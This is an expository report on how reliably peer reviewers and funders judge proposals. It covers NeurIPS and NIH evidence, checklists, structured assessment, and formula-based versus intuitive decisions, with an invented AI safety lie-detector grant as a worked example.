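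After the 2021 experiment, when two committees had disagreed about a paper, the organisers showed the people who had overseen it what the other committee had written. These people called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. Some disagreements had a definite cause, such as an error in a proof that only one committee noticed.

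Being more selective makes the choice more arbitrary. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. These honours went to about 3% of the papers, while the conference accepted about a quarter. UK AISI funded about 8% of applications in the first round of its Alignment Project, which is between those two rates.

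Agreement about which proposals to reject doesn't show that reviewers are especially good at spotting weak work, because two people who reject most applications at random will also agree on most rejections. This partly explains why reviewers are often said to agree about bad proposals and disagree about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, for example, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee upheld 85% of rejections and 49% of acceptances, while chance would have upheld 77% and 23%. Disagreement was therefore about 35% lower than chance would produce for both rejections and acceptances.

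Pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better in that study. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, the research area, and the depth of the review, and found that most effects were small. A funder probably can't reduce this disagreement much just by choosing reviewers more carefully.

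A funder that already collects several scores for each proposal may be able to estimate the noise in its decisions cheaply. *The Review Lottery* (2026) does this for ICLR, a machine learning conference like NeurIPS, without sending each paper to a second committee. It simulates two three-person committees, and the share of papers on which they disagree matches what NeurIPS observed with real committees in 2021.

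### What more reviewers can fix

Averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable. If one reviewer has a reliability of R₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers:

**R = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)**

If R₁ is 0.2, a fifth of the variance in scores (the standard deviation squared) comes from what all reviewers see in a proposal, and the other four-fifths is noise that differs between reviewers. When a funder averages five reviewers' scores, the shared part stays at 0.2 but the noise falls to 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16, so the reliability rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.16), or about 0.56. With 16 reviewers, the noise falls to 0.05 and the reliability reaches 0.8.

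The last column of this table assumes that one reviewer's scores correlate with results at 0.2, and that the reviewers' errors are independent.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Going from one reviewer to five helps a lot, but the next eleven add much less. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would only raise the correlation with results to 0.45. Using sixteen reviewers for each of the more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project would take at least 12,800 reviews, compared with 1,616 for the 101 that reached the shortlist. So it makes sense to use a few reviewers at the first screen and more for the proposals that pass it.

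Averaging reviewers' scores cancels out much of the noise, because some reviewers score too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose that only half of the shared variation in reviewers' scores reflects the proposals' true worth, and the other half reflects a liking for famous laboratories. Sixteen reviewers would still reach a reliability of 0.8, but their average would correlate with true worth at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 without that bias. The funder would see the same level of agreement among reviewers in both cases.

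Reviewers who talk to each other can also come to share errors. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to about 6,000 scores from the whole 2014 conference. They estimated that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, roughly half of the variance in scores was common to everyone reviewing a paper. If that is right, one reviewer has a reliability of about 0.5, and the average scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of only 0.29 for one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence treat the 0.5 and the 0.55 as consistent, but 0.5 is the reliability of a single reviewer, while 0.55 is the correlation between committee averages.

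The most likely explanation is that a paper's reviewers agreed partly for reasons specific to their committee. They may have influenced each other in discussion, or the person assigning them may have picked people who think alike. Either way, three reviewers from one committee gave less information than three independent ones would have.

### Whether scores predict results

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study which found that grant reviewers' scores predicted research results. They took 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and counted the publications each grant produced within five years, the citations to those publications, and related patents. NIH converts reviewers' scores to percentiles, with lower numbers for better applications. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer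 citations and 7% fewer publications.

Those figures already allow for the applicant's publication record, experience, earlier grants and institution. Without that adjustment, a panel could look perceptive just by giving good scores to famous people. The NIH reviewers apparently noticed something in the applications that a CV doesn't show. They also predicted rare successes fairly well, as a score one standard deviation worse went with 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% of their year.

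NIH staff also seem to have chosen well when they occasionally funded applications despite poor scores. About 1% of the grants had percentile scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, their scores would rank them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better did get significantly more citations than the rest. But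 of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

Both papers can be right, because they address different questions. Fang and colleagues found that each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a ten-point difference would mean about 96 fewer citations. That is large compared with the average of 291 citations per grant in the full data set, but the standard deviation was 574, so individual grants varied far more. A funder would therefore gain a good deal from following the scores across thousands of grants, but would learn almost nothing from them when choosing between two decent proposals.

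Fang and colleagues note that their figure of 96 may be too high, because papers have tended to attract more citations over time while tighter budgets have improved the scores of funded grants. Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, so these trends are less likely to distort their 15%.

### Why funded projects give a distorted picture

Both papers looked only at funded grants, which weakens the correlation between scores and results, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose scores correlate with results at 0.5 across all applicants, and both follow bell curves. If a funder supports the top-scoring 20% and checks the correlation among its grantees, it will find only about 0.26. The reviewers are just as accurate as before, but the grantees' scores are fairly close together, so differences in score explain less of who succeeds, while luck matters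 as much as it did among all applicants.

This partly explains the low correlation in Fang and colleagues' analysis. The scores explain about 1% of the variance in results, which means a correlation of roughly 0.1, or 0.09 using the more exact figure they give for citations. Correcting for the restriction with the same bell-curve assumptions gives a correlation of about 0.19 for all applicants. That is only a rough guess, because citations are very unevenly spread and nobody can observe what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

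Whether to correct for the restriction depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to use reviewers at all needs to know how well they would do across all applications. A funder that has already narrowed the field to twenty strong proposals and can afford ten needs the low figure, which is the correlation among strong proposals. Fang and colleagues were mostly concerned with the second situation and suggested choosing at random among the best fifth.

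Conference data can show how rejected work turned out, which NIH data can't, because a rejected paper has already been written. Cortes and Lawrence found citation counts for all 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, and for 680 of the 1,264 that it rejected. They used the logarithm of the counts to limit the influence of a few highly cited papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations at 0.22 among the rejected papers, but at a statistically insignificant 0.05 among the accepted ones. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

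Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Some of the difference between the two correlations arises because the accepted papers had a narrower range of scores. With bell curves and a clean cut-off, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers was only 0.05, so the conclusion may be partly right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the two correlations suggest. The conclusion also conflicts with Li and Agha's results, in which scores were most informative among the very best applications and did little to predict which grants would produce rarely cited papers.

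Reviewers at NeurIPS also rated whether a paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. The impact rating correlated with citations at 0.16 and the confidence rating at 0.25, both more strongly than the overall score did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. A funder that cares about impact may do better to ask reviewers about it directly than to rely on an overall quality score.

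### Scoring ideas before anyone tries them

Unlike NeurIPS reviewers, who see finished experiments, funders have to judge plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can do this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They took research ideas about prompting language models that experts had already scored, some from human researchers and some from an AI model. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Six of the projects were about AI safety.

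Restriction of range is much less of a problem here, because the researchers didn't work only on the ideas with the highest scores. Even so, the ideas' early scores poorly predicted the scores of the finished projects. Overall scores before and after the work correlated at 0.16 for the 19 human ideas and −0.09 for the 24 AI ideas. Reviewers' excitement about the AI ideas correlated at −0.32 with their excitement about the finished projects.

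These samples are tiny. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores are also noisy expert opinions, which would lower the correlation even if the early reviewers had judged well. So the study gives no sign that experts are good at predicting which ideas will work, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

It offers clearer evidence of a shared bias. Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI projects averaged 3.4 and the human projects 4.0. The difference between the later scores could be chance, but the AI scores fell significantly further than the human scores on all four measures. The AI model dates from 2024, so the comparison between human and AI ideas is probably out of date. The reviewers' mistake still matters, because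 they overrated a whole class of proposals, and adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

The reviewers' comments suggest an explanation. Reviewers of the ideas often assumed that the method would work and scored the paper they imagined would follow. One of them wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Once there were results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons with older methods, high computing costs and improvements too small to matter. One reviewer had been excited by an AI idea because it included a study with native speakers of many languages, but the researcher who carried it out had to use an automatic test instead. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six AI ideas, though leaving those ideas out did not change the main results.

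A grantmaker can guard against some of this. For the lie-detector proposal, she can ask what the team would learn if the detector failed, and whether the budget covers the most attractive part of the plan. She can also pay for a small pilot first. The projects in the study took about 100 hours each, which would cost little compared with a $300,000 grant.

### Picking organisations

A funder that backs an organisation bets on people who may change their plans several times. The closest evidence on how well experts pick organisations comes from business, where success is easier to measure.

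*The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) studied experts who forecast whether early-stage ventures would reach the market. The experts rated each project on 37 characteristics, then combined the ratings in their heads, looking for both critical flaws and strong points. In this report's terms, this is structured gathering followed by an overall judgement, so the study provides little evidence about unaided judgement. A simple model that counted the good and bad signs separately reproduced 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts. It also correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes for ventures outside the data used to build it.

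*Assessing the Commercial Viability of Seed- and Early-Stage Ventures* also supports expert judgement. Engineers with some business background assessed more than 500 ventures on 37 criteria, and their accuracy was "surprisingly high". Four of the criteria were statistically significant: expected profitability, development risk, how well the product worked, and protection of intellectual property.

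When most ventures fail, accuracy figures like these can overstate a forecaster's skill. If nine out of ten fail, anyone who predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time and never identify a success. A funder that hopes for a few great successes would learn more from the share of eventual successes that the experts picked and the share of their picks that succeeded.

Judges did much worse in a business plan competition in Nigeria. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (2019), McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with how the businesses had fared three years later. The scores were uncorrelated with survival, employment, sales or profits. Simple models based on characteristics such as age, gender, ability and business sector had some predictive power. Machine learning was not noticeably better, and none of the methods predicted well. According to a World Bank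 blog post on the study, a single reasoning test, Raven's matrices, often did as well as the more complicated models.

McKenzie and Sansone analysed winners and non-winners separately, so the prize money can't explain the result. But everyone they studied had already got far enough to submit a business plan, so this is another case of restriction of range, and the judges might have done better with the whole pool of applicants. The judges also had a harder task than the experts in the venture studies, who only had to say whether a product would reach the market. This suggests that funders of AI safety organisations can put more trust in a judgement that a team will produce nothing than in a ranking of several competent teams.

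A trait that predicts business success well may be a poor basis for awarding a grant. Men in their thirties did better in the Nigerian data, but that could reflect the obstacles other people face there. A work sample would be a fairer criterion than age or sex, and more relevant to a research organisation.

### What carries over to AI safety

The grantmaker in the lie-detector example assumed that her intuitions correlated with results at r = 0.3. The measured correlations are mostly lower. They include about 0.09 for funded NIH grants (perhaps 0.19 after correcting for restriction of range), 0.22 for rejected NeurIPS papers, and a very uncertain 0.16 for human research ideas. If she used 0.15 instead, her corrected estimate would fall from 38 to 29. A grantmaker who thinks her r is higher should be able to cite a record of predictions, or something she knows that ordinary reviewers don't.

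In a small field, an expert reviewer may have worked with the applicant or heard why an earlier project went wrong. But the applicant may also be her friend, former student or rival. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, but a funder that needs to judge the team can hardly do the same. In a 2017 study of NIH, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding reviewers who know the applicants' work could therefore make funding choices worse, though this doesn't justify letting reviewers judge their close friends.

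Agreement among reviewers is also weaker evidence in a small field. Five AI safety researchers who trained in the same programmes and read the same forums may share views about which agendas are promising. They would then agree more than five reviewers with less in common, and the Spearman–Brown formula would overstate how much their average rating reveals about a proposal's worth. A funder can ask statisticians or machine learning researchers outside the field to check whether an experiment is sound, since that takes little knowledge of AI safety. Outsiders who can judge whether an agenda matters are harder to find, so a shared mistake about agendas is more likely to go unnoticed.

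Mistakes that reviewers share do more harm when funding is concentrated. Cortes and Lawrence point out that it may be better for different committees to make different errors, so that the same type of paper isn't rejected every time. At least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 appeared in other venues, many of them well regarded. In AI safety, where one foundation supplies most of the money, a project that its grantmakers wrongly reject has far fewer other sources of funding.

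## Splitting the question: checklists and structured assessment

Adding reviewers doesn't remove the mistakes they share. A funder can also split the question of whether a proposal is good into several narrower questions for each reviewer, and keep the answers separate. People use the word "checklist" for several tools that do this, and each catches different mistakes.

A reminder checklist makes sure nobody forgets a step. For the lie-detector proposal, the grantmaker's checklist might include phoning a referee, asking which other funders have seen the application, and considering whether she herself has a conflict of interest. This keeps her from deciding without facts that were easy to get, but it doesn't help her interpret the referee's answer.

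A funder can set minimum conditions and reject any proposal that fails one of them. The lie detector has to read a model's internal activity, so a team without access to any model's internals can't do the project, however persuasive its leader is. Minimum conditions stop a strength in one area from hiding a fatal flaw in another. But they do damage if the funder requires things that are merely desirable. Requiring every project leader to have a doctorate, for example, would exclude some excellent teams.

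Structured assessment is for qualities that proposals have to different degrees, such as how well a team is likely to deliver. It is meant to limit halo effects and to stop reviewers from judging one team on its budget and another on its theory. But it doesn't help if the funder has chosen criteria unrelated to results.

### The surgical checklist

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They include the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and a count of sponges and needles. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals before the hospitals adopted the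 checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

At one hospital, the improvement has an obvious explanation. With the checklist, the share of patients needing antibiotics who received them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical-site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The hospital had only 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for about a third of the overall fall in complications.

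The result at another hospital is harder to explain. Its teams already carried out all six safety steps tracked in the study for 94% of patients, and this figure didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Similar results with and without an observer in the room don't rule out the Hawthorne effect, because staff knew about the study either way.

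*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no statistically significant change in deaths or complications when hospitals across the province adopted checklists. It compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths, but not a fall of up to a fifth.

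Urbach and colleagues suggest that Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist properly. The province didn't require formal team training, and the hospitals' figures, which showed the checklist being used in at least 98% of operations, were self-reported. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. That comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams may be least likely to finish it when a patient is in trouble.

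They also suggest that the earlier results overstated the checklist's benefit. Hospitals that volunteer for a study may try harder, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Poor use of the checklist is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had a special programme for introducing it. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their initial death rate was half that in the 2009 study and about three in five went home the same day.

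Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies with conflicting results, and none of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* assigned the checklist at random.

A checklist seems most likely to help when people often skip a step that is known to work, as with the antibiotics. Funders know of few steps like that. One is calculating whether an experiment has enough data. Asking about conflicts of interest takes so little effort that it can be justified without a trial. A list of twenty vaguer points would be much harder to justify.

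### Checklists for machine-learning papers

Machine-learning conferences ask authors to complete checklists when they submit papers. The NeurIPS form, reprinted at the end of *FormCoach* (2025), requires an answer to each question and one or two sentences of justification. The organisers reject papers that omit the form, but a "no" is not generally grounds for rejection. It is therefore a reminder checklist whose only minimum condition is that authors include it. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the topics covered that year included error bars and the computing power needed to repeat each experiment.

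Checklists seem to change what authors report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that after language-processing conferences introduced a checklist, reporting rose for eight of ten items, then stagnated over the following year. However, researchers had checked the earlier papers by hand, while the later figures came from authors' answers, so some of the rise may come from authors assessing their own papers generously.

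Reviewers were lukewarm about the checklists. At two of these conferences in 2021, 17% called the checklist very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of the reviewers NeurIPS asked in 2019 said the answers had helped them evaluate a paper. These figures don't measure whether other researchers could reproduce more of the results, which was the purpose of the checklists.

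### Structured interviews

The evidence for structured assessment is stronger and comes mostly from hiring. In a structured interview, the interviewer rates every candidate on the same traits, using scales fixed in advance, before reaching an overall view, whereas an unstructured interviewer asks whatever seems interesting and forms an overall impression.

For years the standard figures for how well such methods predict job performance came from a 1998 summary of research. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that many of these figures were too high. The table gives some of the old and new correlations, as listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives a low estimate, which the correlation should exceed in about 90% of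 settings.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Unfavourable setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The mistake was in the correction for restriction of range. Researchers had calculated the correction from studies of job applicants, where the restriction can be severe. They applied it to every study, though about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job. Most of those people had been hired by some other method, so the restriction was usually slight. Sackett and colleagues admit they had used and taught the faulty approach themselves.

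The revision lowered both interview figures but widened the gap between them. Structured interviews, with a correlation of 0.42, now explain about 18% of the variance in job performance, compared with 4% for unstructured ones. A funder is unlikely to see a correlation that high among its own grantees, partly because these estimates correct for errors in measuring performance. The advantage of structure probably carries over best to judging whether a team can deliver, since that is closest to what an employer wants to know. The interview results are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers can predict the importance of a research agenda.

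Interviewers can still use intuition in a structured assessment. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony describe an early case. Overall impressions of recruits had predicted success in the Israeli army poorly, so in 1956 Kahneman had interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the overall impressions. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and the two together predicted best. The article gives no figure for the gain.

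### The mediating assessments protocol

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned this kind of interview into a general procedure, the mediating assessments protocol. Mediating assessments are the separate ratings that assessors make from the evidence before they reach a verdict.

The funder chooses a handful of criteria before anyone reads the applications. If failing one criterion is enough to reject a proposal, reviewers assess that one first. For example, it makes little sense to study what a new technology will cost before asking whether it will work.

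Reviewers then rate each criterion using only the evidence relevant to it. The rating reflects how strongly that evidence favours the grant, regardless of how important the criterion is. Ideally, different people rate different criteria without seeing each other's scores, so that an impressive demonstration doesn't raise the rating for management.

Each rating should also start from a base rate. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*, recommends comparing each case with similar ones wherever possible. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol keeps a list of dozens of founders it has met, asks which of them a new founder most resembles in, say, technical skill, and records the answer as a percentile. Percentiles also expose a reviewer who puts 40% of cases in the top 10%, as Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* points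 out. But a founder's percentile doesn't show how often similar founders succeed, so the firm also needs to record how their companies turned out.

Nobody gives an overall opinion until all the ratings are in, unless someone finds a fact that rules the proposal out. In an interview reported by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition".

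At the decision meeting, the committee goes through the criteria one at a time. Members consider each proposed rating individually and then as a group, and change it if the evidence warrants. They discuss whether to make the grant only after they can see all the ratings, and then they vote.

The venture capital firm said that the new process was no slower and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. These are the impressions of people who had chosen the method, and measurable effects would take years to appear, according to the article. The main evidence for the whole protocol is therefore the hiring research.

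### Six criteria for the lie detector

The invented scheme below has six criteria. The first four come from the four predictions in the grantmaker's verdict on the lie-detector proposal. The other two cover whether anyone will use the results and whether the project could do harm. Each score has an anchor, a written description of what a proposal must show to earn it.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
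|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound experiment | A flaw would make any result meaningless | The plan lacks a basic control or enough data | Controls and data are adequate, but one rival explanation remains | The plan can rule out the main rival explanations, and a pilot has run |
| Ability to deliver | Nobody on the team has finished a similar project | A member has helped on one | The leader has led one to completion | This team has finished one together |
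| Relevance to advanced AI | There is a known reason why the method would fail | The proposal gives no reason to think it would work | The proposal makes an argument that others can check | The argument has survived outside criticism, and tests on successive models support it |
| Need for the grant | Another funder already covers the work | The work would probably go ahead much as planned | It would go ahead much later or on a smaller scale | The team has shown that it would not go ahead |
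| Route to use | The proposal names no user | It names users, but nobody has asked them | A user has said what result they would need | A user has committed staff or data to trying it |
| Control of harm | Serious harm is likely | Serious harm is possible, and there is no plan to limit it | There is a credible plan to limit the likely harms | Reviewers looked for specific harms and found none that was serious |

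The grantmaker gives the experiment a 2. The team will compare its detector with simpler methods, but it plans to test on only 40 statements, half of them false. If the detector classified 28 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 55%, which is barely better than guessing, to 82%, which would be quite useful.

The grantmaker gives ability to deliver a 3 because the leader has completed a similar project with other colleagues. She then looks up 20 earlier grants to new teams with similar leaders and finds that 11 of the teams finished their main experiment on time. The 3 therefore means slightly better than even odds of finishing on time, which is lower than she would have guessed after talking to the leader. She gives relevance a 2 because the proposal doesn't discuss whether a more capable model could learn to hide its lies.

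A colleague who hasn't seen these scores rates the other three criteria. Without the grant, a student would do the work a year later as part of a thesis, so need gets a 3. Route to use also gets a 3, because a testing team at an AI company has said how few false alarms it could accept. The main danger is that a company will trust the detector too much, but the applicants plan to publish the cases in which it fails, so the last criterion gets a 3 as well.

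The grantmaker can use the ratings to decide what to ask next. The team can easily fix the sample by testing 400 statements, which would narrow the range to about 65–74% if accuracy stayed the same. It may have no good answer about relevance, in which case the committee has to decide whether a detector that might work only on today's models is worth $300,000. Without the ratings, a committee impressed by the leader could easily have missed that question.

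A funder should test its anchors before relying on them, for example by having two people separately score ten old applications and compare the results. If their scores on a criterion often differ by two points, its anchors are probably ambiguous. If almost every application gets a 3, the anchors don't distinguish between the proposals the funder has to choose from. Reviewers apply their own standards to words such as "strong" or "excellent", so it is better to name something they can point to.

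### When the structure stops working

Criteria can overlap. If reviewers score "ambition", "novelty" and "potential for breakthroughs" separately, they count originality three times, which favours unusual ideas over careful replications. They will tend to cite the same sentence of the proposal under each heading. To check whether two criteria overlap, a funder can try to describe a proposal that would score high on one and low on the other, and should merge the two if nobody can.

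Ratings can also move together when the criteria are distinct. A reviewer who gives one team all 4s and another all 1s may be recording one overall impression under all six criteria, which is known as the halo effect. But good teams are often good at several things, so a funder should compare scores across reviewers before concluding that this has happened. Suppose that ratings for delivery and relevance correlate at 0.8 when they come from the same reviewer but at only 0.1 when they come from different reviewers, and that two reviewers' ratings on the same criterion correlate at 0.5. Allowing for the reviewers' noise, the two qualities themselves correlate at about 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. Most of the 0.8 therefore comes from each reviewer's overall impression. This method can't detect an impression that all the reviewers share.

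People tick boxes without doing the work, so near-perfect completion, like the 98% that Ontario's hospitals reported for the surgical checklist, is a reason to check. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes a rating scale with written anchors, developed to assess how surgical teams actually deliver the checklist. A funder can require reviewers to cite a page or a phone call for each score, and have someone check a random sample. Identical justifications across many applications are another bad sign.

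Applicants learn to tailor their applications to the scoring criteria. This can improve the project, as when a team adds a proper sample-size calculation to earn a 3. It is a problem when only the application improves. Scores then rise from one round to the next while grantees' results stay the same, and claims that look solid on paper turn out to be unfounded when someone phones the supposed user. Keeping the anchors secret would make this tailoring harder, but it would favour applicants who know the grantmakers. Publishing them and verifying the most important claims is probably better.

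The form may also leave out something important. For example, the lie-detector team's leader might have to leave a government testing group that can't replace her. None of the six criteria covers this, and it could easily outweigh a good score for delivery. Reviewers typically reveal a gap like this when they keep departing from the ratings for the same reason, or keep putting the same worry in an unrelated box. Complaints can also reveal gaps. *Reproducibility in NLP* found possible gaps in its checklist by reading authors' comments on papers whose reviewers had mostly called the checklist not useful.

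An open question at the end of the form, such as "What would change your mind that we haven't asked about?", lets reviewers raise such a concern. They should answer it after the ratings and before the overall verdict, and give a reason that colleagues can check. If the same answer keeps coming up, the funder can make it a criterion in the next round and apply it to everyone. Adding criteria halfway through a round would make it too easy to invent one that suits a favourite.

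## Combining the parts: a formula or an overall judgement

Once reviewers have rated the lie-detector proposal on each criterion, the funder must combine the ratings into a decision, either by a formula or by an overall judgement. Psychologists have compared these two methods for more than seventy years, mostly for predictions about patients, students and employees.

### Formulas against experts

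The psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in which he reviewed about 20 studies and found that experts almost never beat a formula. He set two rules for a fair comparison, which *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) restated. The expert and the formula should have exactly the same information, and researchers should test the formula on cases they didn't use to build it. A formula with many adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in one group of cases and then fail on the next.

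In the best-known comparison since then, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, roughly half, the two were about equally accurate.

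The evidence closest to grantmaking comes from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with what happened.

| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
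| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations concerned, and often had more information than the formulas used. But some formulas were tested on the same people whose data had been used to set their weights. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

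Formulas with equal weights avoid the problem because they have no weights to fit. Eight of the 25 comparisons used them, and the formula beat the experts in all eight, with an average correlation of 0.33 against the experts' 0.23. This matters for AI safety funders because they have no results to calculate weights from. Across all 25 comparisons, the experts had the higher correlation only once, in a study of 38 students.

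### Why simple formulas do well

Dawes (1979) explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at deciding what to look for and at rating it, but bad at combining the ratings. His clearest example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. Pathologists rated features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their ratings of the separate features did predict survival, though only modestly, so those ratings contained useful information that was lost in the overall ratings.

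One cause of this loss is inconsistency. A grantmaker might give a team's track record a lot of weight when judging one proposal, then barely consider it when the next is brilliantly written. Researchers can measure the harm by calculating the weights that best reproduce her past verdicts and applying them to every case. This model of her judgement contains only her average habits, yet it usually predicts better than she does. In one study, such models did better than 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they were based on.

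Dawes mentions one published exception, in which loan officers correctly identified 74% of firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, while models of the officers' judgements were right for 72%. Another researcher then rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models now beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

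Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan found that weights chosen at random did about as well as the judges' weights, as long as every criterion counted in the right direction. This suggests that the judges' weights were not especially good, even when applied consistently.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
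|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat fitted weights except in the first row, where researchers had 861 patients to learn from. Dawes suggests that fitting is worthwhile only with 15 to 20 cases for each criterion. A funder with six criteria would need 90 to 120 grants with measured results.

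The last row is somewhat unfair to the judges because they were the admissions committee that had chosen the students. Their ratings of those students therefore covered a narrower range, which lowered the correlation. Only 23 of the 111 students had ratings that could be compared.

Adding up several weak criteria works because each one contributes some information while their errors partly cancel out. Suppose there are M criteria, each of which correlates with results at v, and any two of which correlate with each other at c. Then:

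**correlation of the average with results = M × v / √(M + M × (M − 1) × c)**

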